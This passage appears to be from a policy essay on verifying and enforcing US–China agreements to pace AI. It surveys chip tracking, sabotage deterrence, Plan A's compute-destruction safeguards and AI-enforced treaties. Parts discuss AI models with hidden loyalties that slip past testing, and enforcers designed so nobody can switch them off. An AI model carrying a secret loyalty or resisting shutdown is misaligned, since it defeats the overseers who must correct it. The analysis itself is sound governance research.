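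Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a forbidden project when more people know about it. If each person on the project had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any year, a project with 500 staff would have about a 92% chance of exposure within a year, but one with 20 staff would have only about a 10% chance. AI that did most of the research would therefore remove potential whistleblowers, much as AI soldiers would remove people who might refuse an order. Even a large staff does not guarantee exposure, as the secret Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

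In the models of pacing, an agreement can fail if cheating takes too long to detect. That delay includes the time needed to find the site where the forbidden work is done. If finding it takes three years, a power sensor that reacts in three seconds does not help.

### What exists and what engineers still have to build

Most of the special equipment is still being designed or tested in small trials. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, describes the people working on it as a small group of engineers. One of their firms is Amodo, which also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on one rack of H200s that combines network taps with recomputation, in which a second computer repeats some of the declared work to see if the results match. The startup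 Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its findings, including the failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in this work, so the results from the independent team at Lucid's site will be particularly useful.

Some parts of a verification system look cheap. Cankaya and colleagues expect that demonstrating their network device would cost about as much as paying a few engineers for a few months. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the initial cost of taps between a data centre and the outside world at less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the much heavier traffic between chips inside the building would be harder and would probably have to be introduced in stages. These estimates exclude inspectors, sealed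 facilities and tamper-proofing.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. New features in chips would take several years to design and spread. Equipment outside the chips might take only months to design and install, though Harack and colleagues say the time and cost of using it at scale are still unclear. They also want rival states to build a neutral data centre together, where computers could check secret data without showing it to either side.

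According to David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, tools for verifying AI workloads were still not ready to deploy in December 2026. He stresses that he is not an expert, but concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow data centres to be turned back on for permitted work, which would make an agreement much less expensive even if cheating were no easier to detect.

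Chinese and Western researchers have begun working on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a Safe AI Forum study, discusses how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims that each could check. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and the researchers think it will take more research, testing and contact with governments and companies to find arrangements both countries would accept. Their agreement across the political divide is encouraging, but they do not speak for either government.

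### Better algorithms, secrets and false baselines

Even the strictest limits on computing might not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year as algorithms improve. At that rate, in about four years a training run of 10^22 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 now. To keep AI's abilities equally restricted, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit to a single chip in about two and a half years. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

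This is why they want to restrict research. If restrictions halved the pace of improvement, the required computing would take two years instead of one to fall to a third, and the chip limit would fall to one chip after about five years instead of two and a half. But a single discovery can shorten that time. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design used in today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Research is also harder to detect than a data centre, particularly if AI does more of it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive pointed to accelerating AI-assisted AI development when he called for pacing in September.

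Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors who monitor every chip in a registered data centre can keep doing so however low the compute limit falls. Better algorithms therefore mainly help those with hidden chips, which makes it more urgent to find existing chips soon.

Secrecy is another obstacle, and Coe and Vaynman blame it for the rarity of arms control. An AI company would not want a rival to copy its models, and an army would not want a rival to learn what it asks AI models. Hashes and sealed facilities could reduce this problem. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's data or its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about applying such ideas to an entire data centre, because they expect that skilled opponents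 could get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

Inspectors also need a reliable baseline for their measurements. Kimpson's program learned its baseline from recordings of permitted work. When one kind of permitted work was missing, it raised alarms almost constantly, so inspectors would have known that something was wrong. When the recordings included forbidden training, it could later fail to raise any alarm during hidden training. Inspectors can test a monitor on work they know to be training, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every bad baseline. They would have to control how the recordings were made and compare the results with other evidence. A chip register has a similar weakness, since a false initial count would stay false however carefully inspectors tracked later shipments.

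Verification could even help a ruler entrench himself. A list of every AI researcher and the location of every large group of chips would be useful to a government that wanted to stop anyone else from building AI. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power, and suggest limiting it to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. Even if they are right that their agreement is safer than none, a looser agreement with less surveillance might be safer still.

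### Whom the AI obeys

Harack and colleagues come closest to addressing military command. They judge that states could verify rules about AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited extent today, and to a limited extent after five years of work. Weapons move around, and armies have strong reasons to keep them secret.

A government could make a narrower promise about which model it uses. Inspectors could take a hash of a model after experts had examined it, then check that police headquarters was running exactly the same model. Amodo gives a similar example in which AI companies could prove that the model they use internally has passed certain tests. Dong adds that AI systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. If the rules required two officers to approve an order, such records could show whether they had.

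None of this would show that the examined model was loyal to the law. If a hidden loyalty affected its behaviour in one situation out of a million, a hundred thousand random tests would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. The loyalty might matter only during a disputed election or a coup, so testers would have to imagine the right crisis and make it convincing to the model. Falsified data-centre records are easier to find because they already exist when the inspectors choose their sample.

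It might be more effective to check how the model was trained. Amodo hopes to make several claims verifiable, including that training follows agreed code and data. If auditors could confirm that, they could search the training material for anything that would instil a secret loyalty, instead of waiting for signs of one in the finished model. They would have to begin early. In 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon*, Tom Davidson, who researches AI-enabled coups at Forethought, discusses how someone might install secret loyalties at a very early stage. If earlier AI systems helped to train later ones, auditors would have to examine those earlier systems too, and some of their records may no longer exist.

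Generals, judges and legislators also need to verify restraint. They have more to fear from their own president's military AI than a rival government does, and they can see secret systems that he would never show to foreign inspectors. A country could therefore let its legislature appoint auditors for military AI without telling other countries how its weapons work. But the auditors could report what they found only if the president let them, and he would have a reason to weaken the audits.

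### What could be checked soon

Governments could begin to use largely existing methods to track new chips, watch for giant data centres and confirm that known sites were switched off. If they paid for several years of engineering, they could probably also confirm that large declared data centres were not training forbidden models. Smaller hidden sites would remain a serious gap in verification, and that gap would grow as algorithms improved.

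Even imperfect checks can deter cheating. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable enough, and the penalty large enough, that complying is the better choice. With a 30% chance of detection, for instance, the penalty would have to be more than about 3.3 times what the cheater gained. Penalties that large are possible for many breaches, but not for a breach that leaves nobody strong enough to impose them.

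Inspectors will probably not soon be able to confirm that an army's AI has no hidden loyalty, and no instrument can measure whether a leader means to give up power. Inspectors might do better to check for practical limits on what the leader could do. A government could promise, for example, to keep enough human police and soldiers that it could not function if they refused to work. Recruitment, payrolls and barracks are hard to fake on a large scale, and citizens and foreign governments could watch them. The promise would still need rules about what those people do, because a ruler could keep them on the payroll while machines did all the important work.

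## Whether agreements to keep the future open could be enforced

Inspectors who catch a government cheating can only report it. Somebody else has to act, which takes resources and carries risk, and each country that dislikes the cheating would rather another country did it. Enforcement is therefore a public good too, and an agreement can fail because of the same free-riding that made it necessary. Researchers have proposed enforcing agreements through sabotage, devices that let a rival switch off data centres, trade measures, and AI systems built for the purpose.

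### Sabotage by rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a kind of enforcement that needs no agreement. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, with anything from a covert cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think such projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so the threat alone should discourage states from starting them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, which is supposed to keep nuclear powers from attacking each other.

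But unlike a nuclear power retaliating after an attack, a saboteur has to strike first, based on a guess about what someone else's computers will soon be able to do. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong of a later plan with the same difficulty, points out that radar stations can detect a missile launch and that both sides know this. With AI, the warning would come from a panel of experts who often disagree.

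Even good experts would raise mostly false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. If one large project in fifty is such a bid, and the experts recognise 90% of the real ones but wrongly accuse 10% of the other projects, only about 16% of their warnings are correct. A government that attacked every project they accused would mostly be attacking ordinary companies, but it might act too late if it waited for certainty.

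A strike could also start a war. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that missiles aimed at the data centres outside Washington could easily lead to a third world war. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a defence of sabotage deterrence, concedes that a state would probably have to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrent to gain a monopoly on power, which is a high bar. A country that sabotages a rival before the rival reaches that point can therefore still deter it, but the rival can also still retaliate.

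At best, sabotage would keep one country from dominating the rest. A government could use fairly ordinary AI to make itself impossible to remove from power at home, and its rivals would have little reason to risk war over that.

### Plan A and the power to switch off a rival's computers

*AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) describes a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts, and calls the least bad plan it knows of. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that stops AI systems from rapidly improving themselves, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country regulates its own companies, but the companies publish their research, so everyone can see what the others are doing. Rivals can also disable each other's computers without bombing cities.

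In the scenario, both governments also track chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce runaway self-improvement.

If the deal collapsed, both countries would resume racing with far more computing power than they had when they signed it. Plan A therefore makes new data centres easy for the rival to disable, an arrangement the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the other country. As a cruder safeguard, American companies would build their new data centres in Mongolia and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada, where the rival could seize them in a crisis. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips first,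 which would have the same effect. He isn't committed to those two countries, and thinks others would volunteer in return for money and influence.

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the computing power added during the deal to dry tinder. He reads the scenario as implying that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as when the deal began, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes AI improve itself five times faster, self-improvement that would have taken a year when the deal began would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

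These figures are very rough. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power slows the process sixfold, with an 80% confidence interval from 3.5 to 8. If increases work the same way, the process could be about 150 to 4,000 times faster by 2040. Even at the low end, a race that would have taken a year would take less than three days.

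Enforcement therefore depends largely on whether a country would really destroy its rival's computers, which Davidson doubts. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could, under Plan A, stop a country from enforcing the deal. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which might by then make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise the cheating country could soon rebuild.

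Enforcing the deal would hurt China especially badly. In the scenario Davidson uses, China would have 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States would have 35%. Each country would also keep some older chips in storage, safe from destruction, and the American stockpile would be ten times the size of China's. By enforcing the deal, China would go from more than half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much. The Americans might also have copied their best models to a safe place before China acted.

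A simple calculation shows how the threat of enforcement weakens as economies come to depend on AI. Let a country's loss from being subjugated by the cheat be 1, and let C be its loss from enforcing the agreement, on the same scale. Enforcement is worthwhile if the chance that the cheat would otherwise subjugate the country, multiplied by the chance that enforcement stops it, is greater than C. If enforcement always works and C is 0.1, a 10% chance of subjugation is enough to justify it. If enforcement works 60% of the time and C is 0.5, the chance of subjugation has to be above 83%.

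Kokotajlo replies that the cost is deliberately high, because nobody should be able to destroy an economy over a tariff. He thinks that if other countries aren't frightened enough to act, the danger is probably smaller than in the race he expects without a deal. This answer is reasonable for accidents, which threaten everyone, but weaker for lock-in. A government could gain permanent control in many small steps, and its rivals would not wreck their own economies to stop any one of them.

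Davidson leans towards starting with a different plan, in which countries ban new data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal failed, the race would then start with much less computing power. Kokotajlo calls this very reasonable, but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Davidson also suggests a more drastic remedy, in which reliable AI systems would bomb a cheating country's data centres without waiting for human approval.

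### Why a country would keep complying

According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A's creators give it or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports the creators' individual estimates of its adoption as 3–15%, and the group's estimate that the agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

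At a constant rate, that works out to about 6% a year, and an agreement would have only about a 4% chance of lasting fifty years intact. Plan A needs only about a decade, and its creators chose a slowdown over a complete halt partly because they expect deals to collapse. Alexander cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which by his count barely lasted two years. A decade might be long enough to make AI much safer, but an agreement meant to stop anyone from ever seizing permanent power would have to last much longer.

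Friedman mainly objects that monitoring can detect violations but cannot give a country a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. China might agree to Plan A because its companies would catch up, but the United States might refuse for that reason. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better monitoring would not produce terms that both countries preferred to racing.

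Friedman also thinks vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. A country that expects to lose its computers has a reason to use them while it can, or to destroy the other side's first. The critic on LessWrong adds that a country whose economy relied less on AI chips might destroy everyone's to gain an advantage. Nuclear deterrence avoids some of this danger because submarines can survive a first strike, whereas data centres placed where a rival can seize them are deliberately left vulnerable.

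Plan A also doesn't say how countries would settle an ordinary disagreement. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators approve the work, but American regulators are alarmed, and the two presidents argue until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critic asked whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Kokotajlo answered that he would welcome a better procedure, but that muddling through with full knowledge of each other's research is still better than the present situation.

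Some readers are more hopeful. *plan a by ai 2040*, a review on LessWrong, says the arguments against a deal are no stronger than those made in the late 1940s against limiting nuclear weapons, and that the Baruch Plan "wasn't hopelessly far from working". Stalin's determination to build a bomb makes that claim about the Baruch Plan hard to believe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, does not endorse the plan as written, but thinks people who call it politically impossible should work on an alternative.

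Friedman suggests starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can take back, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. Each breach would then harm the victim less, so countries could learn whether their rivals kept promises before risking much. But if superintelligence arrives within a few years, this gradual approach may not have progressed beyond hotlines and test visits by then.

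### Trade pressure and the country in second place

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade in order to get a deal that binds both countries.

Governments are more likely to use trade restrictions than to destroy data centres, because they can impose restrictions gradually, aim them at particular industries, and lift them when the other side complies. Trade restrictions also don't require an advance agreement about who builds data centres where. But they work slowly, and a country about to gain a decisive lead could ignore them for a few months. They are better suited to getting a rival to sign an agreement, or to punishing small breaches, than to stopping a final attempt to seize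 power.

How well trade restrictions enforce a deal also depends on its terms. For example, if restrictions would do China 5 units of harm a year, and being behind does it 1 unit of harm in the first year, 2 in the second and so on as the leader pulls away, China is better off leaving the deal from the sixth year. If the deal lets China catch up, staying does it less harm each year, and a modest threat can keep it in the deal. So even someone who cares only about American interests has a reason to offer China a way to catch up, provided the deal is worth having.

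China could also restrict trade in return. The critic on LessWrong lists goods in which China leads the United States, including batteries, rare earths, electrical transformers and industrial robots. He is unsure that China will stay behind in AI, or that its leaders would believe an eight-month American lead was dangerous. If they don't expect to lose the race, they will want better terms.

Davidson fears that letting China catch up under Plan A would leave it well placed to win a race if the deal collapsed, and that a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. Americans who share this fear will want to keep the lead that Chinese negotiators want to remove. Offering China a share of the benefits might help. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20%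 chance of nothing. He thinks China might let the United States develop superintelligence alone in return for a credible promise of shared power and respect for China's sovereignty. However, once the United States had superintelligence, China would have no obvious way to make it keep that promise.

One country could also start regulating without a deal. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first, and he told Lawfare in August 2026 that this would make an agreement with China more likely. He suggests that companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses that progress would slow by 25–50%, and that Chinese progress would slow too, because much of it draws on American work. A country could do this without trusting any other, but the limit would not stop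 a rival that could make progress through its own research.

### Treaties that machines would keep

In an AGI-enforced treaty, AI systems built to uphold the agreement carry out its terms, so the parties cannot easily withdraw. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes how two countries might make one. They would design all their military and police AI to obey the treaty, and each would check the other's systems. If a later president ordered the army to break the treaty, the army would refuse.

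An enforceable treaty could solve the commitment problem, because a rising power's promise would no longer depend on what its leaders wanted once they were stronger. With such a treaty, Germany could have believed a Russian promise of moderation in 1914. MacAskill expects some of these treaties to appeal to both sides, since they would avoid the waste of war and economic conflict. He adds that they could last indefinitely but would not have to.

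Verification is the difficult part, because each country would have to read the goals of the other's AI systems from their internal workings. Inspectors cannot do this now, and MacAskill claims only that it should be possible in principle as the science advances. A single hidden loyalty to one country might turn the joint enforcer into that country's weapon. The enforcer would also have to watch for anyone building armed machines outside the treaty, or the agreement would bind only the forces that both sides knew about.

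Plan A ends with a similar arrangement. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that AI is safe, governments give it control of what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents still make policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to help anyone attempting a coup. Davidson's automated bombers would do a narrower part of the same job, and would do it earlier. Human enforcers may be too slow or too reluctant, but giving their decisions to a machine also makes the agreement harder for people to change.

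### An enforcer that nobody could remove

To stop every attempt at lock-in, an enforcer would have to detect plots anywhere and overpower the plotters. It would also have to prevent anyone from switching it off, because a would-be dictator would try that first, so activating it would itself be a lock-in event.

An enforcer that only prevented permanent rule could still be worth having, since it might leave people free to decide nearly everything else. But its designers would have to specify what counts as permanent rule, which could be hard. A party might win twenty elections in a row because voters like it, and a religion might convert almost everyone by persuasion. If the designers drew the line in the wrong place, the mistake could last as long as the enforcer.

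Waiting to build an enforcer would give its designers time to find mistakes, but it would also give somebody else time to seize power. Suppose an enforcer built today has a 20% chance of a serious permanent flaw, and the chance of a bad lock-in without an enforcer is 2% a year. The world should wait if another year's work would cut the chance of a flaw by more than about 1.6 percentage points. Early on, research might easily achieve that. In a crisis, with the yearly risk at 20%, even a perfect enforcer a year later would be no better than a flawed one now. People are therefore most likely to build a permanent enforcer during a crisis, when they have had the least time to get it right.

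### Agreements that expire

MacAskill proposes making major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. His more recent example is Intelsat, the project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and members started negotiating permanent terms five years later. Those terms took effect four years after that. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

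A country that is unprepared when an AI treaty expires might lose its independence, whereas one that disliked Intelsat's permanent terms risked worse telephone service. Each party to an AI treaty would therefore prepare in advance and see the other doing the same. As the expiry date approached, the threat of later punishment would weaken, and both might start to cheat. With Davidson's figures for 2040, the ensuing race would last about 14 hours, and an hour's head start could decide it. The treaty's expiry would be more dangerous the longer the treaty had let computing power accumulate.

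The parties could reduce this danger by negotiating renewal several years early and by relaxing the limits gradually. They would still have to decide what would happen to the limits if they could not agree. If the limits lapsed, the country best prepared for a race could demand concessions. If the limits continued, the country that benefited from them could refuse to negotiate, which would make the treaty permanent in practice. When the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had their one chance to reconsider it, they made it permanent.

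MacAskill also mentions an expiry date measured in computation instead of years, which would suit a society whose thinking is mostly done by AI. That date could arrive sooner than people expected. If the world's computing doubled every year, an allowance equal to 20 years of use at today's rate would run out in about four years, and human voters might have to reconsider a constitution before the next presidential election.

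A machine enforcer might be easier to remove on schedule than a human ruler, who would find reasons to stay in power. Engineers could design the machine to shut down on a fixed date unless every party renewed it. But other people would need to confirm that it would shut down, which is as difficult as confirming who controls it.

### Shared control, narrower powers and the right to leave

The parties could divide an enforcer's power instead of limiting how long it lasts. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect with five enforcers. Each has a 70% chance of joining a justified action, and a would-be dictator has a 10% chance of capturing any one of them. The calculation assumes each enforcer decides independently.

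| Enforcers needed to act | Chance of stopping a real breach | Chance that the dictator captures enough to act |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99.8% | 41% |
| Any three of five | 84% | 0.9% |
| All five | 17% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of the five enforcers looks like a good compromise, but the risk of capture is low only if the enforcers are independent. If all five used copies of one AI model, the risk would return to 10%. Governments can also collude. Davidson notes that if Europe joined Plan A with its own advanced AI, some of its data centres might be within reach of China but not of the United States. The United States would then have to rely on China to stop Europe, and China and Europe might instead cheat together.

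Some countries already have part of the power needed to enforce an agreement. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the chip supply chain, and could increase their influence by building more factories. They could refuse to supply a country that broke an agreement. That would slow the country's growth but would not affect the chips it already had.

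Another approach is to have the enforcer protect only people's ability to change their rulers and laws. For example, it could stop a president from cancelling an election but could not interfere with the result. This would reduce the damage from the designers' mistaken opinions, but they would still have to decide whether voters could abolish the protection. If voters could, a single bad election might lead to the end of elections. If they couldn't, the protection would be locked in, though it is probably among the least objectionable rules to lock in.

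A dictator might also preserve people's right to change things but make sure that nobody used it. MacAskill expects that after AGI, rulers could design most new beings, including AI citizens, to approve of the regime. These rulers would not need to cancel elections, so an enforcer that watched only for cancelled elections would not detect the problem. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to control how people create and educate new minds, which is no longer a narrow task.

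Exit rules involve a similar choice. Japan gave two years' notice before it left the naval treaty, and its rivals had time to build ships. Two years would be plenty of warning before a race that took a year, but the notice would also prompt everyone to start preparing. And if a race took 14 hours, a country could comply until the last day of the notice period and then cheat. The limits would have to stay in force until both sides had removed the extra computing power, and each would want the other to go first.

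Having a machine enforce the treaty makes the choice of exit rule starker. If any one party can leave and take its army out of the system, a ruler who wants to entrench himself will leave. If everyone has to consent to an exit, one party that benefits from the treaty can keep the others in it forever. Requiring a large majority avoids both extremes but gives a powerful minority little protection, so powerful countries would probably refuse to join, which would leave the treaty with little to enforce.

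### Binding the government that enforces the rules

An agreement against entrenchment inside a country has an additional problem, because the government that enforces it may be the one that wants to break it. Under Plan A, each country supervises its own AI companies. Kokotajlo argues that the plan would still make dictatorship less likely, because several companies in several countries would have comparable AI, so no leader could gain a huge advantage, and because published research would expose attempts to build secret loyalties into the AI.

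Publicity helps only if someone can and will act on it. China might destroy American data centres to avoid being conquered, but it is unlikely to do so to save the US Constitution. In one of the roughly 100 war games that Kokotajlo's group has run, the AI systems were safely under human control, and the American president used them to become a dictator. He then divided the world with Xi, while Europe and many Americans tried and failed to stop them. One game is no guide to how likely this is, but it shows that two rulers who watch each other closely may prefer dividing power between themselves to a deal that limits them both.

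Privacy is a practical test of whether a government would limit itself. The critic on LessWrong objects that Plan A would route nearly all AI use through computers that governments could monitor. It would guarantee consumers the option of unrecorded conversations, but only on computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, and would allow a million times as much without that protection. Nothing in the plan would force governments to honour even the small guarantee. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that the alternatives involve worse surveillance. Another commenter argued that any plan to spread power could be altered slightly to concentrate power in the people carrying it out, and that they would choose the altered version.

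The AI Futures Project says it is especially uncertain about how the United States should govern AI at home. Kokotajlo suggests a law that lets the government stop dangerous projects but gives the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversight of the president's decisions. MacAskill likewise recommends that more than one branch of government oversee military AI. But if a president ignored judges and legislators, they would need soldiers and officials to enforce their rulings and laws, and AI might by then have replaced those people.

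Codes like those that keep chips running under Plan A could give legislators some power of their own. Engineers could design military AI to stop accepting the president's orders after 90 days unless the legislature sent a new code. At present, a president who exceeds his powers wins if everyone else hesitates. With such a code, he would need a majority to renew his control every 90 days, so hesitation would work against him and no legislator would have to be the first to refuse.

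Requiring legislators to renew the code would create a new way to disarm the country, since an enemy that killed or cut off enough of them could leave the army without orders. Splitting the code among members in different places would help, but a president could still arrest them, and a majority loyal to him might renew it every time without debate. He could also order engineers to remove the device. They would have to refuse, or at least tell the legislature, while there were still human soldiers who could back them up.
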